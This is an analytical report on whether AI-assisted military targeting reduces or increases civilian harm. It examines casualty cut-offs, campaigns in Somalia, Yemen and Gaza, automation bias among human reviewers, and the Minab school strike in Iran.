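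In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that decision support can cause a similar problem even when a commander makes the final choice. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which US forces and some of their allies have used. If the expected number of civilian deaths is below the cut-off, an officer may be able to approve the attack without asking a superior. But whether the attack is lawful depends on the target. Five expected deaths could be excessive in an attack on a single lookout but not in one on a missile aimed at a city. Dorsey fears that officers will start to treat any attack below the cut-off as lawful, and that software that quickly estimates deaths will strengthen the habit. She also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A commander who first reads an estimate of three deaths may still expect about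 three after hearing that another family has moved in.

Defenders of numerical cut-offs reasonably reply that commanders must estimate the harm somehow, and that an investigator can check a written estimate more easily than an unspoken guess. The cut-off determines who must approve an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. But a government can change the cut-off overnight. Israel reportedly raised its cut-off during the Gaza war from one civilian to 15 for each senior Hamas member, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An attack expected to kill ten civilians would have exceeded the old cut-off but not the new one, although the law was the same.

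The estimates may also be inaccurate. Lewis and Ilachinski found that armed forces do not use the results of real strikes to correct their damage models, which would require good casualty records. Software could reduce anchoring by showing a range instead of a single figure, or by having commanders make their own estimate first, but it could not determine how many deaths a given military advantage is worth.

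### Dignity

Some critics would object to killing by algorithm even if it saved civilians. They believe that anyone who takes a life should at least recognise the victim as a human being, which a machine cannot do. The objection applies to killing enemy soldiers too, so a lower civilian death toll does not answer it. *Robots and Respect*, a philosophical study of the debate between Arkin and his critics, finds the argument that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

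In Arkin's description of modern war, pilots and gunners already kill people they never see, and distance helps them forget that the dead were human. If dignity requires a killer who thinks about the victim, much of existing warfare violates it too. The dignity objection therefore applies more widely than its supporters may want, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The objection is weaker for decision support, which leaves the choice to a person, but it becomes strong again if that person approves names from a list without thinking about who they are. Dorsey worries that systems which reduce civilians to data points make their deaths easier to accept, though a civilian who appears as a data point in an alert is still safer than one nobody has noticed.

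### More strikes and shorter wars

Most protective proposals aim to reduce the harm from each attack. As the earlier example of monthly strikes showed, that does not settle the total:

**Total civilian deaths = strikes × deaths per strike**

If AI halves the deaths per strike but armed forces carry out four times as many strikes, then:

**(4 × strikes) × (½ × deaths per strike) = 2 × the original total**

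With deaths per strike halved, the total falls only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

Where a shortage of targets limits the number of attacks, AI can remove that limit, though commanders still decide how many attacks to make and aircraft and ammunition still constrain them. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a Washington Post investigation which found that Israel used AI to generate targets in Gaza after exhausting a list compiled over years before the war. Staff are likely to have less information about targets they find in a hurry, so deaths per strike may rise along with the number of strikes. The opposite could happen if better information let a force achieve the same result with fewer attacks. In Afghanistan, CNA tracked the number of civilians harmed and the share of strikes that harmed civilians. When it warned in January 2011 that the share was rising for several types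 of operation, headquarters changed its practices, and both figures fell.

Supporters of speed also argue that winning faster saves lives. Cantwell told the magazine that killing the enemy first should mean fewer civilian casualties overall. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, recalled that restrictive rules had made the US miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people had died as a result. Nobody can know, because the Taliban might have surrendered or chosen another leader if Omar had been killed.

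If the monthly toll doubles, as in the formula above, the war must end in less than half the time to save lives. In the war with Iran, the first day's strikes killed the country's supreme leader (Channel NewsAsia, *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*), yet US forces were still attacking in April and struck again in July. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that air power failed against Iran even with the help of AI. One war cannot settle the matter, since it might have lasted longer without AI, but it gives little support to the idea that rapid targeting wins wars quickly.

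### Cheaper force and more wars

Another objection is that governments may start more wars if they expect fewer casualties. Arkin acknowledges this objection and says he has answered it elsewhere. One possible answer is that it applies equally to body armour and battlefield medicine, which few people would give up.

The strength of the objection that AI could make war more attractive depends on the tool. A robot that replaces soldiers removes one of voters' main reasons to oppose a war. An alert about a family in a courtyard saves no soldiers' lives, and would make war more attractive only if leaders could use it to promise few civilian deaths. No one has a good way to measure this effect yet, because governments go to war for many reasons and the technology is new.

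### Tools built to protect and tools built for speed

Lewis and Ilachinski saw no sign that armed forces were seeking tools for their value in protecting civilians. Even precision-guided weapons, which officials often present as humane, were a way to hit military targets more effectively. Official statements about AI also emphasize military effectiveness. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped leaders in the Iran war decide "faster than the enemy can react". The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that the Pentagon, in targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations". The revision also contains new material on reducing civilian harm.

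AI tools designed to protect civilians produce warnings and can delay or stop an attack, so their developers should measure how many civilians the tools fail to detect. Other tools are designed to produce targets or plans faster, and their developers measure the time saved. Claims that these faster tools also protect civilians need separate evidence, because time saved is not a measure of civilian protection.

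The distinction can be unclear in practice. Palantir's check looks for civilians, but it is part of a system that armed forces value for its speed, and the check could increase the number of strikes. Deptula said that in 2015 approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, partly because some attacks required complete certainty that they would harm no civilians. Software that gave that assurance in minutes would make each approved strike safer for civilians, but it would also allow many more strikes.

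Faster planning can help civilians if staff use the time they save to check targets again, but they could also use it to carry out more attacks. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew did not need to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the two were children.

Deptula sees no use for these tools in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. An anonymous Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such a war would make protecting civilians more important, because its speed would put them at much higher risk and Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. The official therefore thought even a small reduction in harm would be worthwhile.

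## Civilian harm in campaigns that used AI

Comparing strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not would be the most direct way to learn whether AI spares civilians. Armed forces rarely disclose which strikes used AI, and a case from Iraq suggests that they may not always know. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. The military later admitted killing one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a car that US forces hit. A spokesperson first said there was no sign that the targeting had involved AI, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer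 had described. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

Researchers therefore have to compare whole campaigns, or the periods before and after militaries began using the software. These comparisons are hard to interpret because governments often change the rules, the targets and the software at about the same time.

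### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compares Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in the table, except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the others.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
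|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The change in risk per strike is less certain. The observed risk rose from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but a gap of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

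The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes several months before Maven arrived, by declaring part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in early 2017. Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. According to The Nation, they could now attack anyone they considered a member of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, even if that person posed no threat to the United States. Officers further down the chain of command could approve strikes. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger each one posed to civilians.

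US strikes began to escalate before Maven was introduced. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number the year before, and Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The "before" period in Shabibi's comparison also includes most of 2017, when the looser rules already applied, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the rules.

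The death counts are uncertain too. A news report archived by News Sniffer describes a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017. The UN described only 14 of the strikes as US-supported and blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of the 57 civilian casualties. Airwars attributes 64 strikes to the US over nearly the same period. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates at least 91 civilian deaths in well-sourced incidents since 2007. The two periods in the table total 104 deaths in only four years, so they probably include some weaker allegations. The US military had confirmed five deaths in all.

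Even more people might have died under the looser rules if analysts had not had Maven. But Manson reports that the first models were at times less than 10 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain. They may have done better in Somalia, because their developers had trained them on drone footage from there. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its reported reply contains no figures. Shabibi himself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

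### Two campaigns in Yemen

The United States bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, in two campaigns. The first, alongside Britain, ran from 12 January 2024 to 19 January 2025 and killed 21 civilians, according to the Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor. The second ran from 15 March to 6 May 2025. In those 53 days the project recorded 339 US strikes and at least 238 civilian deaths, or 0.70 per strike.

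The rate for the first campaign depends on how strikes are counted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites 930 strikes, which with 21 deaths would give 0.02 deaths per strike and make the second campaign about 31 times as deadly per strike. But that total is almost identical to the 931 raids that the Houthis' leader claimed for 2024, along with 106 deaths, according to Yemen Monitor's *Houthi Leader Claims 106 Killed, 314 Injured in US Airstrikes in 2024*. The Yemen Data Project's totals are lower because it counts all hits on one location within about an hour as a single strike. By its count, the whole earlier campaign had fewer strikes than the 339 in 2025, so the earlier rate was above 0.06 deaths per strike and the increase was at most elevenfold.

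Other investigators also found a large increase. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), based partly on site visits, documents five civilian deaths in the first campaign and 208 in the second. Middle East Eye (2025) reports that Airwars counted at least 224 in the second campaign, compared with 258 in all earlier US actions in Yemen since 2002. The Pentagon has admitted to 153 deaths, and Responsible Statecraft notes that 15 Pentagon assessments were still pending.

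US forces had Maven during both campaigns, so the introduction of AI cannot explain the difference. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that Maven had helped them find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. They may have relied on it more in 2025, but no public record shows how its use changed.

The targets changed between early 2024 and the 2025 campaign. In January 2024, ACLED (2024), which collects data on conflicts, described attacks on missiles and launchers that were about to fire at ships, an approach meant to keep casualties low and avoid escalation. A launcher on open ground usually has few civilians near it. In the first week of the 2025 campaign, 55 percent of 38 strikes hit non-military sites, according to Yemen Data Project figures in *US Killed 25 Civilians in First Week of Renewed Bombing Campaign*. The deadliest attack, on the fuel port at Ras Isa, killed 84 civilians,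 more than a third of the campaign's total. CENTCOM said it wanted to destroy the port's ability to receive fuel, so it had chosen a workplace as its target. Excluding that attack, the campaign killed about 0.46 civilians per strike, still up to seven times the earlier rate.

US policy also seems to have changed. The Guardian reports that Airwars interprets the higher death rate as a sign of this. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed a requirement that the White House approve strikes outside formal war zones, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026).

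Civilian casualties per strike also varied within the second campaign. By 7 April, the Yemen Data Project (2025) had recorded 142 civilians killed or injured in 131 strikes, or 1.1 per strike. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 563 casualties in 208 strikes, or 2.7 per strike. Because the rate more than doubled in a few weeks, a similar change after new software is introduced is weak evidence about the software's effect.

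### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" in Gaza

Most of what is public about Israel's targeting software comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers whom he did not name. Their accounts and earlier reporting describe three systems:

- **The Gospel**, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other facilities to attack. A book review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, cites an increase from 50 to 100 targets a year to 100 a day.
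- **Lavender** suggests people. It gives residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, as Fortune (2024) relates. At one stage it had marked 37,000 people.
- **"Where's Daddy?"** tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families, according to The Conversation.

According to the extract in Longreads (2024), one of Abraham's sources said that officers spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly confirming that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

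Ynet reports that the military approved Lavender for wide use after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and found it 90 percent accurate. That figure appears to be the share of marked people who belonged to an armed group, so it already accounts for how rare fighters are in the population. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch only mistakes involving women. Accuracy would fall if the military lowered the score required to mark someone, because the additional people would have weaker links to the groups.

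The officers also described high limits on civilian deaths. One said he had permission to kill 15 to 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking person, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine instead gave a limit of 15 for attacks on senior members, so the accounts do not fully agree.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this description. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. Its directives require analysts to check independently that each target meets the legal definitions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* also quotes the IDF denying that the database is a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack.

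These accounts differ partly in wording. A database that cross-references sources can also produce scores, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The factual dispute is whether analysts made the checks the directives require. The directives don't show how often staff obeyed them. The six anonymous officers described their own experience, which may not have been typical, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

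Even if the officers are right, much of the harm came from human decisions. Early in the war, the military cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required to confirm a target from two to one, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in The Progressive's *End the Use of AI in Warfare* (2026). It also reportedly used unguided bombs against homes to avoid using expensive ones on people it considered unimportant. More than two million people lived in a strip of about 365 square kilometres, where almost any large bomb puts civilians at risk. An army with the same rules and bombs but no AI would also have killed many civilians.

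Without AI, the Israeli military would probably have attacked fewer people. Brianna Rosen, in the Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, argues that AI let the military pursue junior militants who would not normally have been worth the effort. She adds that nobody knows how much of Gaza's death toll is due to AI. Watching thousands of people until each one goes home would take an enormous staff. "Where's Daddy?" automated that work, which may have made it practical to attack people at home on a scale that analysts alone could not have managed.

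Attacks on people at home endanger their families whether or not the target is correct. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations, which found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on protecting civilians, explained that a target may be easier to find at home at night, when relatives are likely to be there too. Software that is better at locating people could therefore increase civilian deaths even if it makes no errors.

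The rules and the software reinforce each other, so it may be impossible to assign a share of the deaths to either. Suppose strict rules allow attacks only on senior fighters, with one civilian death per strike, while loose rules also allow attacks on junior fighters, with five civilian deaths per strike. Analysts can find 50 fighters by hand, all of them senior, or 500 with software, of whom 60 are senior.

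| | Analysts alone | Analysts with software |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 50 strikes, 50 civilian deaths | 60 strikes, 60 civilian deaths |
| Loose rules | 50 strikes, 250 civilian deaths | 500 strikes, 2,500 civilian deaths |

The software adds 10 deaths under strict rules and 2,250 under loose ones. Loosening the rules adds 200 deaths without the software and 2,440 with it. The question of whether AI or policy caused the deaths in Gaza may therefore have no answer, but it still makes sense to ask how many of those people would have lived if the military had kept its old rules or had not had the software.

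RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that machine learning could in theory help analysts combine intelligence and identify targets much more accurately, but that the benefit depends on what an army uses it for. An army could use a list like Lavender's to remove doubtful names instead of adding new ones.

### Evidence of reductions, and a fair test

The first Yemen campaign is the best candidate for a case in which AI reduced civilian harm. US forces had Maven and killed few civilians in a year of bombing, which is evidence that AI-assisted targeting can coexist with low civilian harm. But the choice of targets explains the result at least as well as Maven does, and there was no similar campaign without Maven to compare it with. In Somalia, recorded civilian harm rose. For Gaza, there is no baseline from a war of similar scale fought without AI tools.

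A fair test would start with better records. For each strike, staff would record whether software first suggested the target, added evidence about a target they already had, or only displayed it on a map. They would also keep a record of the suggestions they rejected. This seems feasible because the US agency that ran Maven at the time had already created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. Analysts would need to copy that label into the strike file.

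Researchers could then compare strikes that followed the same rules, were aimed at the same kinds of target, and used similar weapons at the same time of day in places with similar numbers of people. The investigators who count the dead should not know which strikes used AI, because knowing could affect how hard they look. A warning tool like the one CNA proposes would be easier to test. Commanders could switch it on for a random half of planned strikes and keep all the usual checks for the rest, at least until they knew whether it worked.

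Comparing individual strikes would still miss any increase in the number of strikes. To account for that, researchers would have to compare the total harm caused by each headquarters. If several headquarters under the same rules received the software in different months, in random order, researchers could compare those that had it with those still waiting. The order must be random because armed forces otherwise tend to send new tools first to where they expect the most fighting.

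The test would also need about 900 strikes with AI and 900 without to reliably detect a fall from 20 to 15 percent in the share of strikes that harm civilians. The Somalia comparison had 217 altogether. The 2026 war with Iran, with more than 13,000 targets, was large enough, provided that some strikes made little use of AI and someone recorded which ones. Independent casualty counts would be essential, because the US military now publishes less than it did. Africa Command, which runs the campaign in Somalia, stopped giving reporters its casualty estimates in spring 2025. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) reported that it had still not resumed in February 2026.

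## Human review of suggested targets and the Minab school strike

Armed forces often answer worries about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. The New Indian Express reports that Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said this about the war with Iran. But *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. An approval shows that someone reviewed the machine's suggestion, but not that the reviewer could have caught a mistake in it. To catch one, a reviewer needs time, information from another source, some knowledge of how the software fails, and the authority to refuse.

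### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software suggests 1,000 targets a day, roughly the number US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, and 20 reviewers work 12 hours each.

**20 reviewers × 12 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 14.4 minutes per target**

If two people must check each target separately, they have about seven minutes each. If the software produced 1,000 suggestions an hour, the rate the head of Maven's agency claimed, the same 20 people would have 72 seconds per target. Fourteen minutes may be enough to confirm that a radar station is at the location listed in the file, but it is probably too short to compare ten years of satellite images and ask another agency about anything odd.

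Reviewers can divide their time unevenly. If they spend five minutes on each of 900 routine targets, they have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. But they have to know which 100 need the extra time, and they will treat a wrong entry that everybody trusts as routine.

Adding reviewers helps only if they use different evidence. Suppose five people check a target, and each catches 80 percent of mistakes. If their evidence is independent, about one mistake in 3,000 gets past all five. If they all rely on the same database entry, in the worst case they all miss the same mistakes, and one in five gets through.

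Authority to refuse is harder to judge from outside. Staff may be formally free to object to a target but reluctant to do so when a commander has asked for 1,000 targets by the weekend. Counting refusals is not enough, because a low number could mean either good suggestions or careless reviewers. Planting known mistakes in the target lists during exercises would distinguish between these explanations. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of bags.

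Reviewers also need to know what the software does badly and what it does not do at all. Someone who knows that detection fails in bad weather can distrust a label on a cloudy image. It is much harder to notice that the software never checks the age of a record, because nothing on the screen shows that the check is missing.

### Automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice from the machine, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

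Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for both errors with students in a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments in front of them that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it. A person reviewing a target often has to search for the contradicting evidence, which should make both errors more likely.

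Professionals make such errors too. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as a missile, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system.

The largest experiment in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course might therefore make reviewers more prone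 to automation bias, although the study compared different people rather than following anyone through training. The participants were members of the public, no lives were at stake, and many people have used AI much more since then.

Evidence from military officers would be more useful. Wood and colleagues cite Lushenko's 2026 study of how AI affects strategic decisions in the US military. Strategic decisions usually allow more time for thought than reviewing a list of 1,000 targets, so even good evidence about them may not apply to target review. Wood and colleagues also mention action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be better, which could make a hurried reviewer even more likely to approve a target.

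Accepting a machine's output can be the right choice. If software is right 90 percent of the time and a reviewer alone is right 80 percent of the time, a reviewer who always follows the software will do better than one who always follows their own judgment. Wood and colleagues cite a philosophical defence of deferring to such systems under certain conditions. To do better than the software, a reviewer has to know when to disagree with it, which usually requires evidence the software did not have.

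### A school in the target database

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was in Minab, a town in southern Iran, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the country's most powerful military force. The school building had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Some pupils were children of Guard officers at the base and others came from local families, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

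The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies US commands with target data, still labelled the building a military target in 2026, although at least one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times ran in September, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not linked to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets, and the entry in that database stayed the same.

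The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times report, explains why corrections can get lost. The main database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. According to The New York Times, the DIA had also historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

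Old images are only part of the explanation. Staff reportedly reviewed the building several times using images that were seven years old, but Bloomberg describes a 2018 image that already shows the painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. If the images staff used were reasonably clear, anyone checking whether the label was still correct could probably have seen that the building was a school.

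### The first day's target list

In late February the Pentagon told planners to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's navy was high on CENTCOM's list. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that negotiations with Iran had just collapsed, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets.

Officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the school site went into Maven with its old label and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. With Maven's help, staff had done in minutes much of the list preparation that took hours in earlier wars. The site then went through the usual human reviews, and confidence that it was a military site remained high at every stage. The reviewers resembled the five in the example above who all trust one database entry.

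Lack of time may not fully explain this. Public accounts do not give the number of reviewers, but if 20 had worked on 1,000 targets for four days, they would have had nearly an hour for each. That is long enough to compare two satellite images, though a reviewer who does not doubt the label has little reason to compare them.

Some CENTCOM staff also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to the same officials, who could not explain where that expectation came from. If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission like the ones in the flight experiment, taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir says it is not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence.

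### The strike and the dead

On 28 February bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff started calling parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across Iran were closing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the missiles hit at around 10:45, while some children were still waiting. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds. The Associated Press could not confirm how many weapons hit the school, but counted at least five damaged buildings in the compound.

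The best-supported death toll is between 157 and 168. The upper figure matches the total in Iranian state media. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. It estimates that between 95 and 111 people were injured.

Earlier figures were higher. Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the total at about 180 in May. Bodies were hard to count after the explosion, and Iran's government used the deaths in its propaganda, so a list of names is better evidence than an official total. It could still omit people whose relatives were afraid to speak to researchers.

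### How much AI contributed

In the first official explanations of the strike, in March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was at fault, but that a common human error was the more likely cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) came to the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. They said that the base would have been on a list of fixed targets that the US had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. The Times compared the strike to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people after the CIA, without using AI, relied on outdated maps and mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency.

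Bloomberg's sources gave the software a larger role, describing a series of smaller failures that included the old intelligence, the rushed planning and too much reliance on Maven. CENTCOM's civilian-protection team, by then down to one person, had not reviewed the site. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

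Both sides accept that people created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, but they disagree about whether Maven made the mistake harder to notice. The September account is better evidence because its sources worked on the inquiry and spoke after months of investigation, while the officials quoted in March described preliminary findings. But the sources in both months were anonymous. Military officials also have a reason to blame a supplier's software, and Palantir has a reason to deny that its software contributed.

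Without Maven, the entry would still have been wrong, and US forces might well have attacked the site anyway, because the Guard's navy was such a high priority. But staff working by hand would probably have prepared fewer targets for the first morning. If US forces had attacked this one a day later, the missiles would probably have hit an empty building, since Iran had closed its schools by then. So Maven's speed may have led to deaths at Minab even if the software worked correctly.

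Reports disagree on whether Claude suggested targets in Iran, and neither The Decoder nor The New York Times connects Claude to the choice of this building. None of the reporting shows that software made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes retired general David Petraeus as saying he believes a person made it.

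### The UN findings

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission classified it as an indiscriminate attack. The school was clearly identifiable as civilian, and the investigators found no evidence of military use. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

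Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the US had intentionally targeted the school building. This means the missiles that hit the building were aimed at it, not at the base next door, but it does not mean the attackers knew children were inside. The mission found recklessness, which it defined as being aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and going ahead anyway. President Trump's statement in June that "nobody" purposefully attacked a girls' school is therefore compatible with the mission's conclusion.

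The recklessness finding is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's account. If every reviewer was confident that the site was military, perhaps none of them knew of a substantial risk at this building. The finding makes more sense for the organisation as a whole. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date, and auditors had warned about the target database years earlier. A force that attacks 1,000 sites using records it knows to be unreliable can expect some of the records to be wrong, even if it does not know which. That does not settle whether any individual would be criminally liable.

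According to The Straits Times, the mission also reported that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other accounts do not mention this. If it is true, planners who learned that the building was a school might still have considered attacking it because of the commander. They would then have had to verify that he was there and weigh his death against the deaths of the children.

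The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and its own findings still appear to be unpublished. Some of its personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to Bloomberg. Lawmakers say the general in charge of the inquiry submitted a first version in April and CENTCOM has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. In May, the head of CENTCOM told Congress that the investigation was nearly finished. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), summarising The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes. After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and described its operations in less than a month.

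### Checks that could have caught the error

Staff had several opportunities to find the mistake, and some were much more promising than others.

| Check | Evidence it would have used | What happened | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the database in 2019 | The analyst's note | The note stayed in a separate system | Very high; a confirmed school would have come off the target list |
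| Compare old and new satellite images | The wall, new entrances and sports field | No account shows that anyone did this before the strike | High, if someone asked whether the building's use had changed |
| Vet the target, an optional check of the intelligence behind it | Analysts' records and fresh images | It is unclear whether CENTCOM requested it | High with fresh images, low if vetters only reread the database |
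| Review by civilian-harm specialists | A map of civilian sites and activity | Nobody on the team reviewed the site | Uncertain; Bloomberg's sources could not say whether it would have been enough |
| Search public maps and business listings automatically | The school's public listing | No account shows that Maven did this | High, because the school operated openly |
| Watch live video before the attack | Children and parents outside | No account mentions live video | Uncertain; it needed a drone over Iran in the first hours of the war |

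The promising checks use evidence from outside the target database. Another reviewer reading the same entry would have added very little. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

AI could have done two of these checks well. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the analysts' error, because it can examine far more images and documents than they can. Computer vision can compare satellite images pixel by pixel, and military experts told him that reviewers would normally have requested this comparison if they had noticed an anomaly. But that requires a person to become suspicious first. Software could compare images for every target and also search public sources, such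 as the Iranian business listings in which Reuters found the school.

The extra work would be manageable. Suppose five of 1,000 targets are civilian sites with old military labels. A tool that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest would produce four correct warnings and about 100 false ones. At 30 minutes each, checking all the warnings would take 52 of the 240 hours that the 20 reviewers in the earlier example have each day. Reviewers could also use the warnings to decide which targets deserve the extra time, which they could not do from the database's labels.

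Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. At Minab, it could have missed the school, as the reviewers did, if it searched only files that repeated the database entry. It would have had a good chance of catching the error if it had access to the 2019 note, recent images or an ordinary online map.

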